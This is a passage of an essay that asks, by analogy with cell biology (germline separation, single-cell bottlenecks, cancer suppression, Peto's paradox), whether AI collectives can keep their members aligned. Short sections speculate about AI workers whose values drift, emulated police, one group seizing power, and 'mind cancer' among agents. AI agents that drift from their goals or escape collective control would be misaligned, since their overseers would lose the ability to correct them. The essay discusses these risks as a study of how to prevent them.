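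Contracts are of little use if the enforcers take bribes or develop aims of their own. In a passage that Dai quotes under *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Shulman suggests that laws to restrain competition among emulations might need emulated police officers, who might themselves have to be superorganisms to keep their values stable. So even a collective that tolerates drift in its workers' values might need police whose values don't drift.

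A reader of *Prefer Law To Values* raised a different objection, that law must also prevent any one group from seizing power. The reader thought this was possible only if many AI systems competed with and restrained one another. Human societies similarly use courts, elections and a free press to check the police.

Neither reply shows that a whole collective needs one goal. A small, closely tested group of enforcers would fit Hanson's observation that values are easiest to share on a small scale. But the enforcers would have power over everyone else, so drift in their values would do more damage than drift in the values of ordinary members.

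### Where the two views disagree

The disagreement comes down to five points that biology or experiments on AI could help to settle.

1. Whether suppressing conflict makes groups larger. Millidge expects that it does, by analogy with bodies. Hanson expects shared values to become less useful and harder to maintain as groups grow.
2. What suppression costs. Shulman expects testing and frequent replacement to pay for themselves. Hanson expects them to slow innovation and perhaps reduce ability.
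3. Whether agreement among members implies persistence over time, which most of Dai's savings do not require.
4. Whether copies share goals. Dai thinks they probably would. A participant in the online discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* doubted that it is trivial to cooperate even with a near-copy of oneself, and expected most AI systems to side individually with the people who created them or worked most closely with them.
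5. Whether having one goal helps groups of AI agents. If conflicts of interest are the main obstacle, agents with a shared goal should increasingly outperform agents with separate goals as groups grow. If Shah's communication costs are the main obstacle, both kinds of group should struggle as they grow, and a shared goal should make little difference.

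## How a single-cell start and a separate germline keep cells aligned

Millidge expects AI minds to grow as bodies did, by suppressing conflict among their parts. Biologists usually credit two features of animal life cycles with keeping cells aligned. In a single-cell bottleneck, each new body grows from one cell, such as a fertilised egg, so its cells start as clones. In germline sequestration, an animal sets apart the cells that will make eggs and sperm early in development, so its other cells leave no descendants in the next generation. Experiments strongly support the bottleneck as a defence against cheaters, but the evidence that sequestration evolved for the same reason is much weaker.

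### How a single-cell start exposes cheaters

Suppose a mutation arises in one cell of a growing animal. Cells that inherit it do less for the body and are more likely to become eggs, so they make up 10% of the body but 30% of its eggs. Assume for simplicity that the eggs develop without sperm. Each offspring grows from a single egg, so 30% of the offspring consist entirely of mutant cells and the rest have none. The all-mutant animals have no cooperative cells to exploit, so they grow badly and leave few young. The mutation spread inside the parent, but it loses in competition between bodies.

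If the animal instead reproduced by budding off random clumps of ten cells, and 30% of the cells available for budding were mutants, only about 3% of the offspring would be free of mutants (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). Almost all the others would be mixtures in which mutants could keep exploiting normal cells. In the terms of Price's equation, starting each body from one cell shifts variation from within bodies to between them.

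The number of founders also determines relatedness. Suppose N unrelated cells start a group and leave equal numbers of descendants. Two cells picked at random from the full-grown group have a 1/N chance of descending from the same founder. Their relatedness is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, so average relatedness is 1/N, or 1 for one founder, 1/2 for two and 1/10 for ten. In the earlier example, a cooperator gave up 0.3 offspring and the group gained 1, so cooperation would spread only in groups with three or fewer founders.

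Even a clonal body does not stay perfectly clonal, because its cells mutate. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multicellularity in animals* that relatedness matters at the gene affecting the behaviour. A new mutation is absent from neighbouring cells, so relatedness at that gene is 0, and two cells can be in conflict even if they match almost everywhere else in the genome. Starting each new body from a single cell removes such differences.

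For example, some mutations in men make the stem cells that produce sperm divide faster, and older fathers pass these mutations on more often than the mutation rate alone would predict. These mutations also cause developmental disorders in children. Because a child grows from one cell, every cell in its body carries the mutation, and selection acts on the mutation's full effect.

A single-cell bottleneck keeps a body's cells aligned with one another, but it doesn't stop their shared genes from changing over generations. If the founding cell carries a mutation, the whole body will too, and only competition between bodies can remove it. Shulman's method of starting every worker from the same saved state can also prevent this drift, because a stored file can stay unchanged while cell lineages keep mutating.

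### Amoebae and fungi in the laboratory

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a slime mould, is useful for testing what happens without a strict bottleneck. When food runs out, thousands of amoebae gather into a slug, which crawls to a suitable place and forms a fruiting body. About 20% of the cells die to build a stalk, and the rest become spores on top. A cheater gets more than its fair share of places among the spores.

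In *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient to maintain multicellularity*, Kuzdzal-Fick, Fox and colleagues (2011) let 24 lines of amoebae evolve at low relatedness. The experiment began with a single cell, but in each round the researchers spread about a million spores on a fresh plate, so new mutants always had other lineages to exploit. Strassmann and Queller report in *Challenges in multicellularity solvable with studies of social amoebae* that after 30 rounds, 18 of the 24 lines significantly cheated their ancestor when mixed with it. About a third of the evolved clones could no longer form fruiting bodies on their own.

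The team also measured how often such mutants arise. They repeatedly restarted 90 further lines from a randomly chosen colony and never let them fruit, so natural selection could not remove cells that had lost the ability. All 90 lines could still fruit. As Washington University in St. Louis reported in *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, the team calculated from this that a colony grown from one cell could reach the size of a blue whale without cheaters ruining it. The calculation covers only mutants that cannot fruit alone, and a whale's body can fail in many other ways. Consistent with the calculation, the team found no such cheaters among more than 2,000 wild clones. In a sample of 88 wild fruiting bodies, 77% contained a single clone.

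The amoeba experiment had no high-relatedness lines evolved under the same conditions for comparison. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) includes such lines, using the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, which grows as a network of filaments. Neighbouring networks can fuse, and nuclei, which contain the genes, then move through the shared network and compete for places in its spores. The researchers evolved eight lines of a normal strain and eight of a mutant that cannot fuse, moving 1% of the spores to fresh food twice a week for 31 transfers, or roughly 205 generations.

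Spore production fell in all eight lines that could fuse, by a factor of three on average, and held steady in the lines that could not. Every fusing line contained types that produced fewer spores than the ancestor when grown alone, in one case about 64 times fewer. Most of these types outcompeted the ancestor in a mixture. Two of the cheaters lost their advantage when the researchers tested them against a strain with which they could not fuse.

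In both treatments the fungus passed through single-celled spores at every transfer, but this protected cooperation only when the colonies that grew from different spores stayed separate afterwards. Wild *Neurospora* colonies stay mostly separate because they recognise and reject filaments from anything but close relatives.

The protection was also incomplete. Low-yielding types appeared in three of the eight lines that could not fuse, and after ten more transfers they made up 53% of one line. Bastiaans and colleagues did not test whether these types were cheaters, but suggest that they may have lived partly on enzymes leaking from their neighbours. Cheaters also did not always take over where fusion was possible. During the same ten transfers, their share fell in six of the fusing lines and rose in two, reaching 100% in one. In one of the lines where it fell, cheaters had an advantage only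 when they were rare.

Raising relatedness part of the way can help some cheaters. In *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity in synthetic lifecycles?*, Inglis, Ryu and colleagues (2017) mixed a cheating strain of *Dictyostelium* with 99 times as many normal cells and treated each of 24 plates as an organism. The cells either grew outward from the centre or started all over the plate, and the researchers started each new plate with spores from either one spot or sixteen.

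Cheaters failed to spread when cells grew from the centre and spores came from one spot, which should produce the highest relatedness. They spread most when cells grew from the centre but spores came from sixteen spots, which should produce intermediate relatedness. The cheating strain also grew faster than normal cells, and growth outward from a centre favoured it. Cancer cells have a similar growth advantage within a body's lifetime.

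Relatedness can also change which strains win for reasons other than cheating. Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010), in *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, mixed eight wild strains of the amoeba. One clone prevailed in all twelve populations at high relatedness, while three clones dominated all twelve at low relatedness. Cheating did not explain the difference, so a change in which strains survive at low relatedness is not by itself evidence of cheating.

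### Bacteria whose cheats act as a germline

An experiment on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* gave cheaters a useful role. Some mutants make a glue that holds them in a mat on the surface of a broth, where they can reach oxygen. Making glue is a burden on each cell, and cheaters that make none still get the oxygen, so they multiply until the mat falls apart.

*Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues, 2014) compares two ways for mats to reproduce. In one treatment, the researchers let a mat grow for six days and then kept only the cheats. The cheats grew for three more days, during which some had to mutate back into glue-makers, and one colony of glue-makers founded the next mat. In the other, the researchers discarded the cheats and passed on only glue-makers. Both treatments had a single-cell bottleneck, so they differed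 only in whether cheats served as a germline.

Each treatment had 120 lines, divided into 15 populations of eight. When a line died out, a copy of a surviving line from the same population usually replaced it. This competition between lines was essential. In an earlier trial of the cheat-based cycle without replacement, all 120 lines were extinct by the sixth generation, mostly because their mats had not produced cheats in time.

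After ten generations, lines in both treatments produced more new mats than their ancestors. Where the researchers discarded cheats, the mats also contained more cells, and better growth of individual cells could explain the whole improvement. Where cheats founded the next stage, the mats contained fewer cells, but each type of cell produced the other earlier and more reliably. In the most successful line, a run of repeated DNA letters in one gene kept gaining and losing a letter, which switched the glue on and off.

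Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that the success of these lines had become decoupled from the success of their cells, and that selection was beginning to act on the line as a unit. Three of them later co-wrote *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), which discusses the limits of this "fitness-decoupling metaphor". One difficulty is that Hammerschmidt's team counted cells after six days in a mat but measured the success of lines over the whole nine-day cycle. Over many cycles, a cell has lasting descendants only if its line survives.

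However the experiment is described, it weakens the assumption that a group must eliminate cheaters before it can evolve as a unit. But the cheats were useful only within limits, because a line died out if they destroyed the mat before the sixth day or failed to turn back into glue-makers.

### Buss's argument for an early germline

The biologist Leo Buss argued in 1987 that animals set their germline apart early because cell lineages competed for a place in the next generation. While any cell can still give rise to eggs or sperm, a mutant gains by joining the germline rather than working for the body. Once the germline is set apart, a mutant elsewhere in the body may multiply, but its descendants die with the body. Cells outside the germline can then pass on their genes only by helping their relatives within it.

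Closing the germline early excludes far more mutants than closing it late. Suppose that one cell division in a billion produces a mutant able to enter the germline. An embryo reaches 16 cells after 15 divisions, so hardly any embryos contain such a mutant at that stage. A body of a trillion cells needs about a trillion divisions, which would produce about a thousand of these mutants. If the germline closes at the 16-cell stage, nearly all of them arise too late to enter it.

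Buss's argument also explains how early closure could spread. If a mutation makes the cells that carry it form the germline sooner, those cells exclude other lineages from the next generation, and all the offspring inherit the early timing. Howe and colleagues add that early closure spreads this way only if it does not harm the body too much in other ways.

The timing differs greatly among animals, as their review shows:

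| Animal | When the germline separates |
|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | After four cell divisions |
| Sea urchin | Between the third and fourth divisions |
| Mouse | About 6.5 days after fertilisation |
| Human | Several weeks after fertilisation |
| *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish | Never fully; adult stem cells make both body cells and germ cells |
| Planarian flatworm | Never fully; adult stem cells make both body cells and germ cells |

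Experiments confirm that early separation can be permanent. When researchers removed the future germline from a 16-cell sea urchin or eight-cell *C. elegans* embryo, it developed normally but its gonads contained no eggs or sperm. But some starfish can regrow their gonads, which implies their adult stem cells can still produce a new germline. Strict early separation occurs in only a few major groups, including vertebrates, molluscs and the group that contains insects and roundworms.

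The cheating Buss described happens in the colonial sea squirt *Botryllus*. When two colonies fuse, some strains stop contributing to the shared body and survive only in the gonads and in stem cells carried by the blood. But Howe and colleagues know of no other animal example apart from cancers, and this one begins when two different colonies fuse, not when a mutant arises in a body that grew from one cell.

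Shulman's saved state works like a germline, because later copies don't inherit the changes a worker undergoes on the job. Hanson's worry that this slows innovation applies to germlines too, since offspring don't inherit a useful mutation in a parent's liver cell.

### Large organisms that never close the germline

Plants, fungi and seaweeds are a problem for Buss's argument. In a tree, stem cells that make wood and leaves can later make flowers, so a mutation in a branch can reach the seeds. Yet some trees grow far larger than most animals, which should not happen if late separation of the germline let cheaters ruin large bodies.

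Buss answered that rigid cell walls stop a selfish lineage from moving through the plant. The plant's structure may also help. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, note that each branch grows from one stem cell or a very small group of them. A mutant therefore tends to fill a whole branch, which then competes with other branches, much as an all-mutant animal competes with normal ones.

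Neither answer covers *Hydra*, sponges or flatworms, whose cells have no rigid walls. Some planarian flatworms should be especially vulnerable, because they reproduce only by splitting in two and so appear to have no bottleneck. Yet such worms have been kept in laboratories for decades and seem to function as well as worms that reproduce sexually. Each asexual worm carries more varied mitochondrial DNA than a sexual one, which gives selection among cells more variation to act on. Researchers have not yet tracked whether selfish cell lineages spread in asexual worms.

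The single-cell bottleneck also weakens Buss's argument that an early germline evolved to suppress cheating. Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues (2016) object in *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* that a selfish mutation in a body grown from one cell has only one generation in which to exploit normal cells. If the mutation reaches an egg, every cell of the offspring carries it, leaving no normal cells to exploit. Because the bottleneck already provides much of the protection Buss attributed to an early germline, cheating could have favoured sequestration only in a much narrower range of conditions.

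### Mitochondria as a rival explanation

Human sperm come from cells that have divided about 30 times by puberty and 400 times by the age of 30. This counts against an older idea that a germline protects genes from damage by keeping eggs and sperm separate from the cells that do the body's work. Radzvilavicius and colleagues therefore focused on eggs, especially their mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy. Mitochondria have their own DNA, and offspring usually inherit them only from the mother.

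In their model, each cell division lowers egg quality by adding copying errors to mitochondrial DNA. But it also gives each daughter cell a random share of the mitochondria, so after many divisions some eggs contain many defective mitochondria and others almost none. Selection can then remove the worst offspring and keep the best.

In the model, a cell's fitness is 1 − x², where x is the fraction of its mitochondria that are defective. If two eggs both have 20% defective mitochondria, they each have a fitness of 0.96. If one has 40% and the other none, their fitnesses are 0.84 and 1. The average falls to 0.92, but the egg with no defective mitochondria can start a line of descendants without the inherited defects.

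When mitochondrial copying errors are rare, animals do better by making eggs late, after many cell divisions have sorted good mitochondria from bad. When errors are common, the extra divisions do more harm than good, so setting eggs aside early works better. In simulations comparing eggs set aside after three divisions with eggs set aside after ten, early separation spread only if copying errors were frequent compared with the damage that mitochondria accumulate over time without dividing. Having more kinds of tissue made an early germline less likely to evolve, contrary to the intuition that complex bodies need one most.

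This matches the broad pattern across living things. Mitochondrial DNA changes 10 to 50 times faster than nuclear DNA in mammals, which separate the germline early. In plants and simple animals such as corals and sponges, which don't separate it early, mitochondrial DNA changes at least 10 times more slowly than nuclear DNA. But these rates are indirect evidence, because biologists infer them from the mutations that survived selection. Early separation might also cause the faster change rather than result from it, since selection for accurate copying could weaken once eggs form after few divisions.

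Radzvilavicius and colleagues also used unrealistic mutation rates in their model. They set the rates well above natural ones to keep the computing manageable, although a longer life cycle of 60 divisions lowered the required rate about a hundredfold. They left out selection among the mitochondria inside a cell. In *The need for high-quality oocyte mitochondria at extreme ploidy*, Colnaghi, Pomiankowski and Lane (2021) later found that such selection was important in a model based on mutation rates from mice and humans. Their model supports the view that mitochondrial quality shapes the mammalian germline, but it does not establish why early separation first evolved.

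### What remains of Buss's claim

The 2024 comparison by Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin is the most direct test so far of whether organisms with these two safeguards have more complex bodies. It covers 129 lineages of animals, plants, fungi and algae, and adjusts for shared ancestry. Organisms that separate the germline early have more cell types for their size, but not more cells. Organisms with a strict bottleneck, meaning no known way to reproduce by budding or splitting, have neither more cells nor more cell types than the rest.

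The result for bottlenecks is consistent with the experiments on amoebae and fungi. Many organisms that bud or split also sometimes reproduce sexually, which starts the next generation from a single cell, and simple models suggest that doing so occasionally is enough to stop selfish lineages from persisting. A single-cell start and a separate germline also tend to occur together, so a strict bottleneck might contribute to complexity indirectly.

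The germline result fits Buss's argument but does not confirm it. The link with cell types disappears when animals are excluded. In the reconstructed family tree, early separation evolved only twice, once in animals and once in a group of green algae, and the algae did not become more complex afterwards. Some other feature of animals might therefore explain the pattern. Early separation could also help for a reason unrelated to cheating, because cells that no longer need to be able to make eggs and sperm may be freer to specialise.

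If the germline evolved to close early because of the danger of cheating in large bodies, larger organisms should tend to close it earlier. Howe and colleagues found no significant relation between when the germline closes and the number of cells. Their estimate is too uncertain to rule out a large effect in either direction, so this is only weak evidence against Buss's hypothesis.

van Gestel and Tarnita (2017), in *On the origin of biological construction, with a focus on multicellularity*, warn against inferring how groups evolved from the features of finished organisms. An early germline now keeps most mutant body cells out of the next generation, but it could have spread for another reason and had this effect as a by-product. It also does nothing about competition inside the germline, such as that among the stem cells that make sperm.

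Buss's claim is most defensible if it concerns only when the germline separates from the body. Howe, Rink and colleagues favour the view that cells first divided into body and germline because specialists were more productive. The earliest animals had so few cells that dangerous mutants would have been rare, as Bourke also argues. As bodies became larger, selection against cheating may have moved the separation earlier, alongside any benefit to mitochondria or development. Finding more harmful mutations in species whose germline separates late would not settle whether cheating played this role, because extra cell divisions add mutations whether or not any cell cheats.

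## How bodies suppress cancer, and whether larger bodies do it better

An early germline keeps a mutant liver cell out of the next generation, but it does not stop that cell from multiplying while the body lives. In healthy adult tissue, a dividing cell leaves on average one successor that goes on dividing. If a mutation raised that average to 1.1, the mutant would have about 190 million descendants after 200 rounds of division, while a normal cell would still have one. Further mutations are more likely among so many cells, and the lineages that divide and survive best displace the rest. In cancer, selection among cells has returned in this way.

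Cancer also provides the best biological test of whether suppressing conflict allows a group to grow, as Millidge assumes in worrying about "mind cancer". If this is true, large animals should suppress cancer much better per cell than small ones.

### What cancer cells stop doing

Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015), in *Cancer across the tree of life*, reviewed reports of tumours and similar growths in animals, plants, fungi and algae, whose complex bodies evolved independently at least seven times. They identified five kinds of cooperation among cells that cancers break.

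| What normal cells do | What cancer cells do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Divide only when the body needs new cells | Keep dividing | Tumours in planarian flatworms contain abnormal numbers of dividing cells |
| Die when damaged or no longer needed | Survive | In a blood cancer of clams, another protein traps and disables p53, which helps to kill damaged cells |
| Specialise | Lose their specialised form | Growths on 7 of 95 brittle stars caught near Plymouth contained pigment cells in an embryonic state |
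| Share food and oxygen | Take more than their share | Many blood vessels grew into muscle tumours in earthworms |
| Maintain the material around them | Destroy it | Cancer cells release enzymes that break down the protein mesh between cells, which lets them invade other tissue |

Some biologists dispute whether the brittle stars had true tumours. But Aktipis and colleagues found disorganised, unspecialised cells in every kind of complex body they reviewed, including plants and seaweeds.

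They call these cells cheaters because breaking the body's rules lets them multiply faster, but they do not regard cheating as an evolved strategy.

### The layers of defence

The earliest defence is DNA repair, which fixes damage before it becomes a permanent mutation. Cells have separate machinery for different kinds of damage, such as a mismatched letter or a break through both strands of DNA. These breaks are especially dangerous because a faulty repair can delete or rearrange long stretches of DNA.

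If damage remains, checkpoints stop the cell from dividing. DNA damage activates the protein p53, which halts division and gives the cell time for repairs. If the damage is too severe, p53 can trigger programmed cell death, in which the cell dismantles itself.

A cell that evades these controls can still divide only a limited number of times. Each division shortens the caps on the ends of its chromosomes, and when the caps become too short, the cell stops dividing for good. An enzyme called telomerase can rebuild the caps, but most human cells don't make it. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* that rodents heavier than 10 kg also suppress telomerase in their body cells, which suggests that this defence is more valuable in larger species.

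Neighbouring cells can restrain a mutant too. Normal cells stop dividing when they are crowded, and the cells of naked mole rats are unusually sensitive to crowding. In fruit flies and mice, healthy cells can also kill weaker cells beside them, a process called cell competition. This removes many defective cells, but some fast-growing mutants can kill their healthy neighbours instead.

The last layer is the immune system, which finds and kills many abnormal cells. Tumours can evade it, and some grow faster because of the inflammation it causes.

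Several layers of control together can protect far better than any one of them. *Evidence for improved DNA repair in long-lived bowhead whale* (Firsanov, Zacher and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which researchers had to disrupt two controls to turn a mouse fibroblast (a connective tissue cell) cancerous, but five for a human one. Suppose each control fails independently in one cell in a thousand. In a body of 30 trillion cells, two controls would both fail in 30 million cells, while all five would fail, on average, in one cell in every 33 bodies.

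In real bodies, the failures of these controls are not independent. A mutation that speeds up division creates more cells in which the next control can fail, and the loss of p53 weakens both the checkpoints and programmed cell death. Five layers that share a component therefore give less protection than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests.

### How much cancer a whale should get

In the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that large, long-lived animals should get far more cancer than small, short-lived ones, because they have more cells that could become cancerous and more time for each cell to accumulate the necessary mutations. Balmain (2022), in *Peto's paradox revisited*, traces the point about time to a 1954 study by Armitage and Doll, who found that human cancer rates rise with about the sixth power of age.

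Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, gives a simple version of Peto's formula, in which risk is proportional to body size multiplied by the sixth power of lifespan. Compare an 80 kg person who lives to 100 with an 80,000 kg bowhead whale that lives to 200:

- The whale is 1,000 times heavier, which multiplies the risk by 1,000.
- It lives twice as long, which multiplies the risk by 2⁶, or 64.
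- Together these multiply the risk by 64,000.

About 39% of Americans get a cancer diagnosis during their lives. A whale whose cells were no better protected than human cells would therefore develop roughly 25,000 cancers and die of one long before reaching full size.

Peto compared people with mice. People have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet the two species have broadly similar cancer risks (Tollis, Boddy and Maley 2017, *Peto's Paradox*). In a more detailed model in *Resolving Peto's paradox*, a mouse with a 1% lifetime risk would be certain to get cancer if it had the size and lifespan of a human or a blue whale. Peto's paradox is the mismatch between the cancer rates expected from size and lifespan and the rates in real species.

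The expectation does hold within species, since taller people and larger dogs get more cancer. Between species, however, the cells can differ. *Can Peto's paradox be used as the null hypothesis* questions the assumption that every cell has the same chance of turning cancerous. For example, cells in large animals use energy more slowly, which may cause less damage to their DNA. An animal's total energy use rises with about the 3/4 power of its weight, so an animal 1,000 times heavier than another uses less than a fifth as much energy per gram. If mutations fell in the same proportion, each cell would be somewhat less likely to turn cancerous, even without any special defence. *Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk* lists this as one possible explanation of the paradox, alongside stronger tumour suppression.

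### Evidence from zoo animals

The largest test, *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021), covers 110,148 adult zoo mammals from 191 species, including 11,840 with post-mortem records. It counted a cancer only if a vet judged that it had contributed to the animal's death. The share of deaths involving cancer ranged from zero in 47 species to 57% in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial.

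Size explained less than 1% of the variation between species in the risk of dying from cancer. In the statistical model, a doubling of body mass lowered that risk by about 3%, for example from 3.82% to 3.71%, and a doubling of life expectancy raised it by about 25%. Neither effect was statistically significant, and the 25% increase is far smaller than the 64-fold increase that Peto's formula predicts. Diet seemed to matter more, because mammals that often ate other mammals died of cancer more often.

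Two later studies did find more cancer in larger species. In *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (2023), Compton, Harris and colleagues used 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. They counted every tumour, whether or not it had killed the animal. For each tenfold increase in body mass, the share of animals with a tumour of any kind rose by 2.1 percentage points.

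For malignant tumours, which invade other tissue, the rise was about 0.65 percentage points and not statistically significant. The rise became significant only when Compton and colleagues accounted for the length of pregnancy or incubation, a result they also report in the journal version, *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025). This adjustment hardly changed the estimate, which became 0.68 points, but made it much more precise. At that rate, malignant tumours would be less than 4 percentage points more common in a 4,000 kg elephant than in a 20 g mouse.

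*No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) analysed 263 species from the same records with a different statistical method. In birds and mammals, malignant tumours were about a third more common for each tenfold increase in mass (plausible range 7% to 66%). An animal 1,000 times heavier than another would therefore have about 2.4 times as much cancer, whereas Peto's formula predicts 1,000 times as much from size alone.

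Butler and colleagues concluded that the paradox does not exist, because they took it to mean that cancer does not increase with size at all. Compton, Vincze and colleagues replied in *Paradoxical indeed* (2025) that Peto's point was about how much cancer should increase with size. Simons made the same objection in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* (2025). The objection seems right, and Butler and colleagues themselves write that birds and mammals have grown larger without the cancer burden expected for their size.

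### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. A tumour that a pathologist finds after death may not have harmed the animal, and a tumour of a given size matters less in a larger body. A 10 g tumour weighs half as much as a 20 g mouse, but it might have no noticeable effect on an elephant. Zoos may also give large animals better care, which would prevent some of their deaths from cancer.

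Dujon and colleagues reanalysed both sets of records with a single method and still found this difference. Larger mammals had malignant tumours somewhat more often but died of cancer slightly less often.

Dujon and colleagues also tested how far their results depended on the number of animals examined. Most species had only about 30 or 40 post-mortems, and some had 20. If 10% of a species gets cancer, there is a 12% chance that 20 post-mortems will find none (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). They shuffled the number of post-mortems among species 50 times while keeping each species' observed cancer rate the same. The increase in malignant tumours with size remained significant in 42 of the 50 trials for mammals but in only 8 for birds. The decrease in cancer deaths remained significant in 45 trials by one measure and 30 by another.

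The statistical method also matters. Vincze's and Compton's teams analysed the percentage of animals with cancer in each species, while Butler's team modelled the number of cases. Lynch considers count-based methods more suitable, because percentages cannot fall below zero and many species have no recorded cases. Dujon and colleagues also used counts but consider the paradox unresolved, partly because zoo animals differ from wild ones in diet, exercise and exposure to disease.

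Large animals may have somewhat more cancer than small ones or about the same amount, but either way they have far less than they would if their cells were as vulnerable as those of small animals.

### Whether fast-growing lineages gained stronger defences

Butler and colleagues looked for the origin of this protection in each species' history. They used evolutionary trees whose branches are longer where body size changed faster than expected, and added up the lengths of the branches leading to each living species. Among birds and mammals of the same present size, species whose body size had changed faster in the past had fewer malignant tumours. They estimated from their model that this history reduced malignancy by 56% in the Asian elephant, but by only 12% in the long-haired fruit bat, which is more than 30,000 times smaller. They found no such pattern in amphibians and reptiles.

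The obvious interpretation is that lineages could become large quickly only if they also evolved better defences. Compton and colleagues object that the measure treats growth and shrinkage alike, so a species that shrank rapidly would also score highly. Such a species might have little cancer because it kept the defences of its larger ancestors. *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences* explores this possibility for birds, which descend from much larger dinosaurs.

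When a lineage evolves larger bodies quickly, its cancer defences could also lag for a time. Breeders created many large dog breeds within the past few centuries, and *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* reports that cancer is the only studied cause of death in dogs that becomes more common with breed size. This suggests that body size can increase faster than defences evolve, at least when breeders protect the animals from the consequences. Butler's result is good evidence that a lineage's history affects its cancer risk, but weaker evidence that the rapid increase in size itself produced better defences.

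Wensink (2016), in *Size, longevity and cancer*, calls the paradox circular because animals can be large and long-lived only if they resist cancer. Lineages that grew without adequate defences would have died out or shrunk, so they would be missing from today's zoos. This supports the claim that large bodies need good cancer suppression, but not that suppression made them large. Naked mole rats, for example, are small, yet more than 380 post-mortems of laboratory animals found no malignant tumours.

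### Elephants kill damaged cells and bowhead whales repair them

Elephants have 20 copies of *TP53*, the gene for p53, including 19 extra copies, according to *Divergent evolution of hepatocellular carcinoma genomes in chimpanzees and humans*. Their cells are unusually quick to self-destruct when their DNA is damaged. This removes potential cancers early but does not prevent all tumours. Two studies cited by Compton and colleagues found tumours of some kind in about 41% of Asian elephants, but their estimates for malignant tumours were 0.4% and 14.6%.

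The elephant's method does not seem to be the general rule. Compton's team exposed fibroblasts from 15 species to radiation and a DNA-damaging drug and found no significant link between the cells' response and the species' cancer rates. Among nine species with known mutation rates, however, those with higher rates had more tumours.

Firsanov and colleagues found that bowhead whale cells needed fewer mutations than human cells to turn cancerous. They had expected whale cells to need more, because a whale's size and lifespan create many more chances for cancer to arise. After fibroblasts from both species were given telomerase, the human cells needed an overactive growth gene and two viral proteins that disable natural controls, while the whale cells needed only the growth gene and one of the viral proteins. The whale cells also had less p53 activity than human cells and were no more likely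 to die after DNA damage.

The whale cells were better at avoiding mutations. They repaired double-strand breaks more often and more accurately than human, cow or mouse cells. When the researchers cut the same gene in cells from all four species, whale cells most often restored the original sequence, while the others more often lost pieces of DNA. Whale cells also contained large amounts of CIRBP, a protein that helps repair breaks. The New York Times (2025) reported that adding the whale version of the CIRBP gene to human cells doubled their rate of DNA repair.

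These experiments used fibroblasts, whereas most human cancers begin in the cells that line organs and cover surfaces. Whale lung or gut cells might have additional defences. Still, the results show that a very large animal can have fewer backup controls than a human if fewer errors reach those controls.

Slower mutation seems to be common in long-lived mammals. *From mice to humans* describes a comparison of 16 species by Cagan and colleagues, who found that cells in the gut lining gain far fewer mutations per year in long-lived species. In most species, these cells therefore have a similar number of mutations by the end of the animal's life. This could explain why longer-lived species do not get much more cancer, but not why larger species don't. If each cell ends up with the same number of mutations, a body with 1,000 times as many cells still has 1,000 times as many chances of cancer.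 Large animals therefore probably need some other protection, such as tighter limits on cell division or, in elephants, faster removal of damaged cells.

### Mice with overactive p53

Stronger cancer suppression can harm the body. In 2002 Tyner and colleagues described mice with a mutation that made p53 overactive. *Cancer Cachexia and Dysregulated Phosphate Metabolism* reports that more than 45% of normal mice developed tumours, while the mutants were highly resistant to them. Yet the mutants lived 96 weeks on average, compared with 118 for normal mice. As they aged, their bones thinned, their skin and organs wasted, and their thigh muscles weighed 2.5 times less than those of normal mice.

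The likely reason is that tissues need new cells to replace those that wear out. An overactive p53 stops or kills too many of the cells that could have replaced them, along with the few that would have become cancerous. Too little p53 is worse, since most mice with no p53 develop cancer at about six months old, according to *p53 as an intervention target for cancer and aging*.

A second group produced a different line of mice with overactive p53, and these mice also had fewer tumours, aged early and died younger. *Increased Arf/p53 activity in stem cells, aging and cancer* attributes the damage in both lines to p53 that had escaped its normal controls. In Tyner's mice, for example, the altered protein lacked the part that lets the cell mark it for destruction, so it kept activating normal p53. The mice therefore show that a defence is harmful when it cannot switch off. They do not show that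 every increase in defence shortens life, and elephants live for decades with their extra copies of the gene.

Better DNA repair avoids killing useful cells, which may be one reason bowhead whales live so long. But improving repair isn't simple, because many proteins have to work together and, according to *DNA damage*, producing more of just one can do harm.

### Why suppression weakens after reproduction

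Natural selection favours a defence against cancer only if it leads to more surviving offspring. Suppose a defence reduces an animal's fertility by 2% and prevents a cancer that would otherwise kill one animal in ten. If the cancer kills animals before they breed, the defence saves 10% of the population's offspring and will spread. If it kills them after they have had 95% of their young, the defence saves only 0.5% and will disappear, even though it would let many animals live longer.

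This helps to explain why human bodies usually suppress cancer during the years when people have children and increasingly fail to afterwards. The explanation fits zoo animals less well, because in most of the species that Compton's team studied, the animals with tumours had usually died before reaching their species' average lifespan. Dujon and colleagues suggest that many of those tumours never affected the animals' health, or that life in captivity caused tumours that the animals' defences had not evolved to prevent.

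A body's defences against cancer can fail after it has reproduced without ending its lineage, because its offspring start afresh from a single cell. In an AI collective meant to run indefinitely, failure would always matter, so the collective would need either much more reliable suppression of cheaters than any animal has or regular restarts from a clean copy, as Shulman proposed for emulations.

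## How insect workers stop each other from reproducing

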